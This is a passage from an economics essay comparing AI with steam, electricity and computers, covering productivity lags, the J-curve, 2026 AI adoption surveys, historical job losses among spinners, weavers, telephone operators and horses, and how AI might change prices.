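On Crafts's figures, information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year from 1974 to 1990, half of the 1.36% annual growth in output per hour. Other sources of growth were weak, though Solow's remark is often read as evidence that computers were doing nothing. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had already concluded that the contribution of computers before 1995 was large relative to those of steam and electricity at similar stages. The American method of adjusting computer prices for quality accounts for nearly 0.2 points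 of the gap with steam, but computers remain well ahead without it.

Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, as the share of American workers using a computer at work reached about half. Retailers and wholesalers, for example, rebuilt their ordering and deliveries around barcode scanners and shared databases. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001, and information technology accounts for the whole increase.

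American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by about 1.3% a year over the following decade. Syverson (2022), in slides on *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slowdowns in 27 of 32 rich countries after 2004. Computers left Americans permanently richer, but they raised the growth rate for only about nine years. A similar surge from AI in the 2030s would be welcome, but it would not be the lasting change in growth that Nordhaus means by an economic singularity.

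### Why the gains came late

Part of each lag was the time the technology took to become cheap and good. Steam power was poor value before high-pressure boilers, and American factories could not buy cheap electricity in quantity until regional power companies expanded during the First World War.

David and Wright blame old equipment for most of the remaining delay. Suppose a shoe factory with steam-driven shafts spends $10 a pair on wages, leather and coal. An electric factory would spend only $7, plus $4 a pair to pay for the new building and machines. A new firm would build the electric factory, because a new steam-driven one would also need $4 a pair for its building and machines, bringing its total to $14. But an existing owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it costs $10 a pair and replacing it costs $11. Keeping the old factory costs less until it wears out or the new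 one gets cheaper. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine whose machines still ran from shafts in 1962. The 1920s were a good time to electrify because firms were building many new factories anyway.

The second cause was complementary investment, meaning everything a firm has to change before it benefits from the technology. Putting a motor on every machine helps a factory little if the machines stay in the same rows.

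Firms also had to learn which changes to make. In the 1890s most engineers recommended separate motors only for the largest machines, because giving every machine its own motor required five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. They were right about the cost but underestimated the value of being able to arrange machines freely. A vigorous defence of shared motors appeared as late as 1926.

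### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the statistics, because much of it produces nothing that anyone sells. Suppose a country has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop their normal work to retrain colleagues, rewrite procedures and sort out old records, so that everyone can use a new technology. In the third year they return to their normal work, and the know-how they created raises output by three units a year.

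| | Output that statisticians count | Know-how created, uncounted | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Year 3 onwards | 103 | 0 | 1.03 |

Measured productivity falls by 5%, stays low for a year and then jumps by 8.4%, roughly tracing the letter J on a chart. Both movements are misleading. In the first two years people produced as much as before, but a twentieth of their output was know-how, which the statistics left out. From the third year, the extra three units are the return on the ten units invested in that know-how. Because statisticians never recorded the investment, they record the return as a productivity gain with no apparent source.

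*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) estimated the missing investment in the United States from how stock markets valued firms' spending on research, software and computers. It found that total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004, which can account for at most a fifth of the slowdown of about 1.5 points in the growth of output per hour. The paper found a small but growing effect for AI.

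The J-curve makes it easy to explain away weak productivity figures, because a rise can be credited to AI and a fall to investment in know-how. To make the idea testable, its supporters have to show the hidden investment, for instance in hours spent on retraining and redesign, and say when productivity should start to rise. A fall without such investment doesn't support the J-curve.

### How lags between countries shortened

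Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, a country started using a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. It was more than a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet.

The trend may be somewhat weaker than that. Their data stop in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, even if some countries were going to take 50.

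Their lag also measures how long a technology takes to arrive, and it can arrive long before many people use it much. Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they started using new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. AI has almost no arrival lag, since anyone with a phone in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. The shorter arrival lags are little help in predicting how long firms will take to use it intensively.

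### How far AI has got

About half of American workers now use generative AI in their jobs. The share rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 in a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Gallup put the share at 50% in February 2026, though only 13% used AI every day (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

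The latest wave of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, from August 2026, found lower use, at 40.5% of workers, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The site does not explain the fall. It could be chance, or the headline number could be based on a narrower definition of use than the quarterly series. The other surveys listed in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* don't settle the matter, because one shows use at work declining while the rest show it rising.

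Generative AI reached half of all workers in under four years. The Harvard researchers calculate that it reached about 44% in a third of the time that personal computers took.

But hours of use are a better match than numbers of users for the table of electric motors, which shows how much of the work the motors did. In August 2026 workers used generative AI in 5.3% of all working hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 6.3% for the spring, up from 4.1% in 2024. AI's share is therefore roughly the same as that of motors in 1899. Even this comparison overstates how much of the work AI does, because a motor did all the work of turning its machine, while a chatbot usually does only part of a task.

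Motors took 16 years to reach 5%, while generative AI took less than four, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If every later stage also went about four times as fast, the counterpart of the 1920s boom would fall between 2031 and 2034. That assumption is doubtful, because reaching 5% took little more than a subscription, while going further requires firms to change how they work. If the share of hours keeps rising in a straight line, it will be about 8% to 11% by the middle of 2030, depending on whether the projection uses the August or the spring figure. That range fits what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected, and is far below their forecast for rapid AI progress.

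Workers reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.1% of all working hours. That averages about 5% for each of the 40.5% who use it, which matches the gain reported in The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI, and the time saved raises output only if workers spend it on more work.

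*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current use as "widespread but shallow". In three-quarters of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but for most tasks fewer than half of the people who do them use AI to do so. Even for the most popular uses, such as reading technical documents, the share is only about 60%. People with nearly identical jobs make different choices about using AI, as one would expect while everybody is still learning. This suggests that better models alone would not close the gap.

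### Firms in 2026

Depending on the survey, the share of firms using AI is anywhere from 18% to 86%.

| Who answered | Share using AI | What else they reported |
|---|---|---|
| American firms with employees, winter 2025–26 | 18% | These firms employ 32% of workers |
| About 6,000 executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | 69% | 89% saw no effect on productivity in three years |
| 2,473 American small-business owners, August 2026 | 86% | 15% had built AI fully into their core operations |

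The lowest figure is the most representative. It comes from a Census Bureau survey in which most respondents are very small firms, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* adds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% use AI. Growth since then has been slow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share ranged from 17% to 20% between December and early May. By August it was about a fifth among the smallest firms and more than a third among the largest, according to a dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg.

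Charts that show firms' adoption of AI doubling in late 2025 may be misleading. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its survey question that November, from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping.

The executives answered a broader question about any AI technology, including older kinds of data analysis. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) ("Doesn't AI raise productivity?"), reports that they estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the past three years and expect 1.4% over the next three. Since 60% expect no gain over the next three years, the 1.4% average reflects the higher expectations of a minority.

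The small-business owners had all attended a training programme run by Goldman Sachs, so they are probably keener than most to adopt AI. Yet The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% of them have rebuilt their core operations around it, which suggests that the reorganisation of production has barely begun.

### When AI does the reorganising

The strongest reason to expect a shorter lag is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, and AI sometimes can.

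In firms that work mainly with information, old software is the counterpart of the old shoe factory. It still runs, and replacing it used to cost so much that owners put up with it for decades. In 2026 that cost fell sharply. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how he moved Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude rewrote the program, which had about 535,000 lines, in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the engineer who did most of the work at GitHub put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

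In the shoe factory example, AI has cut the $4 to perhaps 50 cents. The owner now compares $10 with $7.50 and switches at once instead of waiting for the old factory to wear out.

But a rewrite is an unusually easy kind of reorganisation. The old program shows what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results. A hospital that wants to rearrange its wards around AI has nothing similar to check against, and its staff, patients and insurers all have to agree. Both companies also make software, so they already had people who could supervise the work. The rewrites are therefore good evidence that lags will be short where the main obstacle is old code, as it may be in parts of banking and insurance, but they are little evidence about lags in industries such as construction.

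AI's improvement also affects the lag in a way that has no good parallel in the history of motors. A firm that spends two years reorganising around one model may find that the next needs a different arrangement. Firms might therefore wait, as some buyers of computers did when prices were falling fast. Later systems could also make the reorganisation unnecessary, if they can work with the old forms and messy records.

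### Farming and industry as the comparison

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks steam, electricity and computers are the wrong precedents for AI. All three belong to a single era of growth, in which each new technology helped keep the growth rate up as the gains from the previous one ran out. The precedents for a change in the rate itself are the beginnings of farming and of industry.

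Hanson fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He gave rounded figures in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008).

| Era | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280-fold |
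| Industry | about 15 years | 60-fold |

Each earlier era multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over, and industry has already multiplied it by a comparable amount. Hanson inferred that another era might begin within a century. If it brought a speed-up like the earlier ones, output would double every three weeks to three months. He considered machines that can do human work the most likely cause, but he based the inference only on the pattern of dates and growth rates. In his abstract, he writes that the data "weakly" suggest it.

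This evidence is weak because three eras contain only two speed-ups. The second was less than a quarter the size of the first, so the next could shrink by the same proportion, giving a 13-fold speed-up and a doubling time of about 14 months. The pattern could also stop. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. Even those two are uncertain, because nobody recorded output for most of the period and the early figures are largely guesses about how many people were alive.

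Hanson also chose his cases after seeing how they turned out. He included farming and industry because growth changed, and left out writing, printing and the waterwheel because it didn't. Historians of technology have proposed so many general-purpose technologies that David and Wright worry the idea is "getting out of hand". Almost none of these technologies began a new era of growth.

The start of industry was also less abrupt than the table makes it look. According to the growth estimates that Crafts uses, British output grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. People in Britain would have seen growth pick up over two or three generations. Hanson can reply that a century was short when output normally took 900 years to double, and that the same fraction of today's 15-year doubling time would be less than two years. Two cases are also too few to show whether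 transitions shrink in proportion to the doubling time.

Electric motors and computers left weak links, tasks that still needed people. If AI also leaves a large group of such tasks, electricity is a good precedent, and the main question is whether AI's boom arrives in the early 2030s or some decades later. If AI and robots can do nearly all the work, electricity is a poor guide to what happens next.

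## Finding earlier cases where jobs vanished quickly

Steam, electricity and computers took decades to change economies, but those are national averages, and a common job could still have disappeared from a single town within a year. The best-known cases of rapid loss are hand spinners and handloom weavers in Britain, telephone operators in the United States, and working horses, though some of these losses were slower than is commonly believed.

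### Hand spinners

Before the 1770s, British women spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn on wheels at home, often fitting the work around farm jobs, and merchants paid them by the pound. Benjamin Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* puts their number at about 700,000 around 1770, or 8% of the population. Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* cites an earlier estimate of more than a million women and children by 1750. The figures differ partly because nobody knows how many hours each spinner worked, but by either estimate spinning was probably the largest occupation outside farming.

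Inventors then built machines that turned many spindles at once, at first by hand and soon by water power. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a contemporary who said that people in one cotton district had given up almost every hand wheel by 1788. Elsewhere the change was slower. In 1791 the new machines made spinners in two Devon towns uneasy but had no noticeable effect on their trade. *The Industrial Revolution* also reports that at Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire the machines had driven out the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to do more work for the same money because they had to spin finer thread.

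Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider reconstructed what happened from more than 200 written sources. The most useful are the notes of Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey in 1834. Of those parishes, 14% reported no work for women and 34% reported little or only irregular work. Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, women could find work in all of them and spun in more than 40%. By the 1830s, none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

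The new factories could not make up for the loss, because they employed too few people and were in the wrong places. In 1851 they employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of them were men and boys. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes how early mill owners who needed fast rivers in remote valleys often took orphans from the workhouses, while women in the farming counties stayed where they were and depended on their husbands' wages and poor relief. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing about it.

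The parish replies are better evidence that women lacked work than of why they lacked it. By 1834 grain farming needed fewer workers too, and the officials who paid out poor relief had some motive to stress the shortage of work. Some historians think women left paid work by choice. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, which would be odd if the women had preferred to stay at home.

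Schneider's best-known critic, the economic historian Robert Allen, agrees with him on this point and calls the spinners "the first example of mass technological unemployment". They disagree about why people invented the machines. Allen argues that high wages gave inventors a reason to mechanise spinning, and he assumes that a good full-time spinner made a pound of yarn and earned eight pence a day. Humphries and Schneider found much lower output and pay in the records of merchants, charities and spinning schools. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, objects that schools taught beginners and that merchants' records don't give the hours worked. He is probably right that those records can't establish how much spinners earned per hour.

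In the fastest districts, hand spinning disappeared as a job in less than 20 years. Across Britain, the damage lasted from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023).

### Handloom weavers

Cheap yarn raised the earnings of the men who wove it into cloth at home. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that from 1793 to 1817 they earned almost twice what they would have without the boom in yarn. Factories then began to weave by steam power.

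| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | 37,000 | none |
| 1806 | about 0% | 184,000 | hundreds |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | about 14,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | about 109,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Between 1820 and 1832 the power looms' share rose from 10% to 55%, yet the number of weavers fell by only about 5%. Mills were selling far more cloth, and weavers kept their work by accepting lower and lower pay. Men who had once earned two or three times a labourer's wage were earning a third or a quarter of a building labourer's wage by the middle of the century. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an official visitor who was surprised to hear in 1840 that there were almost as many cotton handlooms as ever. Allen's figures imply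 a large fall by then, so either the visitor's informants or the estimates are wrong. But anyone tracking only the number of jobs in the 1820s would have missed the collapse, because pay fell first.

The power loom replaced the handloom even though it was initially slower. The first commercial model, from 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good weaver managed 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to operate it for less than handloom weavers earned. Once another machine prepared the yarn, a worker with an assistant could tend two looms.

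Allen calculated that, at the weavers' high wages, a standard piece of handwoven cloth cost 300 pence, which the power loom could match at 33 passes a minute. If weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, relative to labourers, the cloth would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed manufacturers did not reach until shortly before 1822. The weavers' high wages therefore made the power loom, which ruined them, profitable almost 20 years sooner.

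The linen industry in Northern Ireland supports this calculation. In the 1840s, manufacturers there still used hand weavers, who worked for about a shilling a day, although a power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. After the famine of that decade, labour became scarce and wages rose, and power looms spread in the 1850s.

Duncan Bythell's 1969 history of the weavers is less gloomy about what became of them. He stressed that plain weaving was easy to learn, that many weavers were women, children or part-timers, and that industrial Lancashire offered other work. His account fits the younger weavers better than older men in villages without a mill.

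### Engels' pause

Britain as a whole grew richer while weavers' pay collapsed. Allen called the decades when output rose but ordinary workers' wages lagged "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. In a 2009 article, Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

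Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted, mainly because they measure the cost of living differently. Allen relied on Charles Feinstein's figures, in which real wages hardly grew before the 1830s. Gregory Clark, using different price data, found that builders' real wages were rising strongly well before then, which would make the pause much shorter.

They also disagree about what caused it. Allen argued in 2009 that machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose first, and wages followed only after owners had reinvested those profits for long enough. In his paper on the weavers, he mentions another explanation, based on a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over existing tasks quickly and employers create new kinds of work for people only later.

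Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that machines had reduced labour's share of income very little. If output per worker and wages both rise by 46%, with wages measured in the goods that firms sell, such as cloth, labour's share does not change. But workers spend most of their wages on food and rent, and if these become 30% more expensive relative to the goods they make, their wages buy only 12% more (1.46 ÷ 1.30 = 1.12). The population of Great Britain grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.5 million in 1841, and for part of that time war and import duties made grain expensive.

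If Allen is right, automation can hold back average wages for two generations. On Crafts's view, the pause is poor evidence that AI would do the same and more a warning about the price of food and housing. The weavers' losses are the same on either view. In Lancashire, building labourers' real earnings rose steadily, farm labourers' hardly changed and handloom weavers' collapsed, so almost no one's earnings followed the 12% average.

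### Telephone operators

In 1920 callers in most American cities still needed an operator to connect them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this work. The telephone company AT&T then replaced local operators with dial telephones and automatic switches, one exchange at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not until March 1939.

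Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this unevenness as an experiment. They dated the changeovers from company records and 26,000 newspaper pages. Their sample was about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. They compared each city before and after its changeover with cities that had not yet changed. The switch took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Afterwards the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% and stayed down.

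Operator employment changed less dramatically nationwide. The country had about 140,000 operators in 1920, 205,000 in 1930 and 194,000 in 1940, including those at private switchboards in hotels and offices. Growth in calls and in cities without dial service hid the local losses. AT&T took almost 60 years, until 1978, to finish converting the country to dial service.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow the women through marriages and changes of name. They compared each operator with working women of about the same age in her neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators from cities that had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less.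 These effects are moderate partly because many operators would have left anyway, as up to 40% quit in a typical year.

Girls who reached working age after the changeover did better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in those cities had been before it. The most likely figure for the change in employment is zero, but the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the operator jobs themselves. Among those with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Waitressing, which paid less, therefore replaced more than half of the lost operator jobs. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression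 had cut demand.

### Working horses

Calum Chace, writing in Forbes, calls horses a case of lasting technological unemployment. He writes that about 22 million worked in the United States in 1915 and that the country has two million today. He says they pulled vehicles, but most worked on farms. His modern figure also appears to leave out most riding horses, since industry estimates of all American horses exceed six million.

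Farm horses disappeared slowly. Petrol tractors were on sale before the First World War, yet in 1940 American farms still kept about 14 million horses and mules, more than half the peak number. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that many farms kept both tractors and horses for a long time. An early tractor could pull a plough, but it could not weed between rows of growing maize without crushing the plants, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. Manufacturers solved that problem only in the 1920s. As tractors spread, horses and their feed became cheaper, which made it easier for other farmers to keep them.

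Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that this delay could occur even if farmers were neither stubborn nor short of information. In their model, farmers adopt the tractor as soon as it pays, and adoption is still about as slow as it was in reality. Waiting made sense because tractors kept improving, and because the extra labour that horses needed was cheap until wages rose around the Second World War. Slow adoption may therefore mean that a new technology is not yet much better than the old one, rather than that people are resisting it.

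City streetcars, by contrast, replaced their horses quickly. Horses or mules pulled the cars on about 70% of the country's street railway track in 1890, but only about 1% in 1902, because companies had installed electric motors. It helped that these horses did only one job, pulling a car along rails, and that only a few hundred companies had to decide to replace them.

### What made change fast

| Case | One task fills the job | Machine clearly cheaper | Few buyers decide | Little else has to change | Time taken |
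|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, fastest districts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Under 20 years |
| Handloom weaving of cotton | Yes | From the 1820s | Partly | No, it needed mills | About 25 years |
| Operators in one city | Mostly | Yes, in large networks | Yes, one company | Yes, after preparation | Minutes |
| Streetcar horses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, it needed wires and power stations | About 12 years |
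| Farm horses | No | Only as wages rose | No, millions of farmers | No | About 45 years |

Cost seems to matter most. Although AT&T was a single buyer, it took almost 60 years to stop connecting calls by hand, because the work became expensive mainly in large cities, where every new subscriber had to be reachable from thousands of others. A central buyer makes change sudden once the machine saves money, but can delay it everywhere until then.

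If a job consists of a single task, an employer no longer needs the worker once a machine can do it. When the work involves several tasks, as it did for farm horses, a machine that does most of them may replace few workers for a long time, because the remaining tasks still need a worker.

These conditions come from a handful of cases that historians chose because they were dramatic. They are a reasonable checklist for judging how fast a job could disappear, but they don't predict what will happen to the people affected. The operators' and spinners' jobs both met most of the conditions, yet the operators' successors found other work and many spinners did not.

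### Applying the conditions to customer support and nursing

Answering customers' questions by phone or chat resembles connecting calls, and the two jobs are similar in size. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) note in *Answering the Call of Automation*, an earlier version of their study, that operators held 1.9% of American women's jobs in 1920, while customer service representatives held 1.7% of all American jobs in 2017. A bank or an airline can decide to automate the work of thousands of agents at once, and its customers would have little to change because they already use the phone or a chat window.

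The uncertain condition is whether the job consists of one task. Suppose a company employs 1,000 agents who spend 70% of their time on routine questions, and an AI system resolves 80% of those questions. The company then needs only 440 agents, or 572 if customers ask 30% more questions because the answers are instant. But if the system resolves only 20% of the routine questions, the company needs 860 agents at the old volume of questions and 1,118 at the higher volume, so it has to hire 118 more. The change in jobs depends on how many problems the system actually solves, and the company may record a customer who gave up as a solved problem.

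If the company needs 572 agents, it may not have to dismiss anybody. If 40% of its agents leave each year, as in AT&T's exchanges, it can reach that number in about 13 months by not replacing them. Unemployment among former agents might hardly rise, but school leavers looking for a first job would find that the company had stopped hiring.

Nursing meets fewer of the conditions. Nurses give medicines, wash and lift patients, notice when someone is getting worse, calm frightened relatives and write records. Suppose the records take a quarter of each shift, and AI takes over all of it. A ward with 20 nurses could in theory manage with 15, but its manager would probably use much of the saved time for patients, and in some places the law sets a minimum number of nurses. Large hospital groups buy centrally, which could make AI record-keeping spread quickly, but the software would not do the other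 three-quarters of the job. That would take robots that can handle sick people safely, and hospitals would have to reorganise their wards around them.

Job titles can mislead here. A nurse who gives advice by telephone all day has a job much more like a support agent's than a ward nurse's, and it could disappear much sooner than a ward nurse's. A support agent who spends the day untangling fraud cases could keep their job much longer than other support agents.

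### Are people like horses?

The horse comparison is about market value. A horse was worth keeping only while its work was worth more than its feed and stabling. Suppose these cost $1 a day and a tractor could do the same work for 80 cents. No farmer would pay more than 80 cents for a day of the horse's work, so keeping it would lose money, however strong and willing it was. Likewise, if an AI system could do an hour of a clerk's work equally well for $1, with no limit on how much work it could do, no employer would pay a clerk more than $1 an hour.

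Economists often reply that people would still have work, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where its advantage is greatest, leaving other tasks to people. This is correct, but the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. Handloom weavers, for example, kept their jobs through the 1820s with no guarantee of a living wage.

People can move to new tasks much more easily than horses can. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that needed judgement, language or dexterity, which horses could not do. Chace replies that AI now competes for that work too, and that nothing guarantees people will get the new jobs. His argument holds only if machines become better than people at nearly everything employers want. As long as some essential tasks still need people, rising output makes those tasks more valuable and can raise the pay of whoever does them.

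Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can also own assets. A worker with a pension fund may own part of the company that replaces her and so share in its profits. This protects people only in proportion to what they own, and many own almost nothing.

The spinners had no vote, and neither did most of the weavers, which may help explain why Parliament did so little for them. Workers today can vote for governments that tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else. Those payments could give people an income without restoring the market value of their work.

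People buy goods and horses don't, but this is a weaker objection to comparing them than it seems. Spending by owners could replace spending by workers, as with the slump that Hill predicted, and no single firm has a reason to keep workers employed just so that they can buy things.

The comparison with horses also understates the danger that a surplus of workers could last much longer. When horses lost their value, their owners bred fewer of them, and the surplus was gone within a few decades. Nobody would adjust the number of people to the demand for their labour.

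Even before machines can do everything, the outcome may be worse than Chace expects. He writes that almost everyone will have a job as long as people can do some paid work that machines cannot. In 1834 Britain had plenty of work that no machine could do, yet women in hundreds of parishes could not get enough of it.

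## Working out which prices would fall

The machines that took the spinners' work also made yarn cheap, which benefited everyone who bought cloth. In Chace's scenario for 2033, the same happens on a far larger scale, and the cost of a good standard of living falls towards zero. The claim that AI will make everything cheaper can mean that some things will become cheap compared with others, or that prices in general will fall. The first depends mostly on technology, while the second also depends on monetary policy, which is how a central bank steers total spending, mainly by raising or lowering interest rates.

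### The same technology at three price levels

Suppose an economy produces only mugs and haircuts. In an hour, a worker can make ten mugs or cut one person's hair. Both jobs pay $20 an hour, because otherwise people would move to the better-paid one. If we ignore materials, a mug costs $2 and a haircut $20. Then better machines let a worker make twenty mugs an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour.

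| | Hourly wage | Mug | Haircut | Ten mugs and a haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $20 | $2 | $20 | $40 |
| After, if the central bank holds wages steady | $20 | $1 | $20 | $30 |
| After, if it holds the price level steady | $26.67 | $1.33 | $26.67 | $40 |
| After, if it lets wages double | $40 | $2 | $40 | $60 |

In all three outcomes, a haircut is worth 20 mugs instead of ten, and an hour's pay buys either one haircut or 20 mugs. People are equally well off in each. Monetary policy only changes whether the basket costs $30, $40 or $60.

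Most central banks in rich countries aim for inflation of about 2% a year. If AI gradually makes some services cheaper, a central bank can keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would, until other prices rise fast enough to make up the difference. Inflation would then stay near 2% even if the price of a tax return had halved relative to the price of a haircut.

The barber in the last row earns twice as much as before without working any faster. This is the Baumol effect, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s while studying the finances of orchestras and theatres. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in his day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with other jobs, or they could leave for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same should happen to whatever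 AI improves least, which may include nursing and building repair.

The effect depends on employers competing for workers. If AI put millions of office workers out of a job and many of them became barbers, barbers' pay could fall, making haircuts cheaper.

### From a cheaper input to a cheaper product

How far AI could lower a product's price depends first on how much of the product's cost it can remove. Suppose a law firm charges $500 for a simple will, of which $200 pays for staff to draft it, $150 for client meetings, and $100 for rent and insurance, leaving $50 in profit. If AI drafts the will for $2 and a lawyer checks it for $48, the firm can charge $350 and make the same profit.

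If AI then becomes 90% cheaper again, the firm saves another $1.80. Nearly all the saving comes when the firm adopts AI, so later falls in AI's price hardly matter to a customer who wants the same will. They matter more for uses that are still too expensive, such as having AI read every document a client has ever signed.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Software Eating the World?* that worldwide revenue from AI software and services was still only about $72 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Making all of these products free would barely move a price index, so large price falls have to come from AI replacing other, more expensive inputs.

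The next step is to look at the remaining costs. The lawyer's meetings, the office and the insurance still cost $250. For a flat in the middle of a city, the largest remaining input is land, and for a night in a care home it is staff. Streaming a film needs electricity and chips, which other users want too. These inputs can become weak links, and their prices rise if people spend the money they save elsewhere on them.

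The last step is to ask who keeps the saving. If every law firm can buy the same AI, competition should push the price of a will towards $350. If only one firm has it, that firm can charge $490 and keep the rest of the saving. The AI supplier can also take a share. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that in 2025 businesses paid $110 billion extra for AI features in software they already used, more than all the revenue from separate AI products. They expect this premium to shrink as the features become standard.

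Owners of scarce inputs can take the saving even when firms compete. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, Bloch (2026) imagines AI agents cutting the commission on a house purchase by two percentage points. The buyer of a $420,000 house saves $8,400, or $42 billion a year across five million sales, and Bloch assumes that buyers keep the money. But if every buyer can afford to pay $8,400 more for the same houses, sellers can ask for more. Unless builders put up more homes, much of the saving goes to existing homeowners.

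Some evidence suggests that firms are keeping the savings. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Bank of America Institute analysts, who wrote in February that recent productivity gains had been going to corporate profits while labour's share of GDP fell. These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show that AI was the cause.

### What people did when prices fell

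Whether cheap goods take a growing or a shrinking share of spending depends on the elasticity of substitution. Nordhaus tested which happens using American data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, comparing each category's change in price with its change in spending. If the categories with the fastest-falling prices gained share, growth would speed up because people would be spending more on the goods that were improving fastest. Nordhaus calls this possibility "Baumol's cost euphoria".

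He found the opposite. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending to things that improve slowly. This reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, enough to leave consumption about 5% lower after 50 years.

Digital goods were a partial exception. Nordhaus looked separately at six categories, including telephones, video and internet services, and found that their prices fell while their share of spending rose in every period he examined. But the statistical test gave no consistent result for these six alone.

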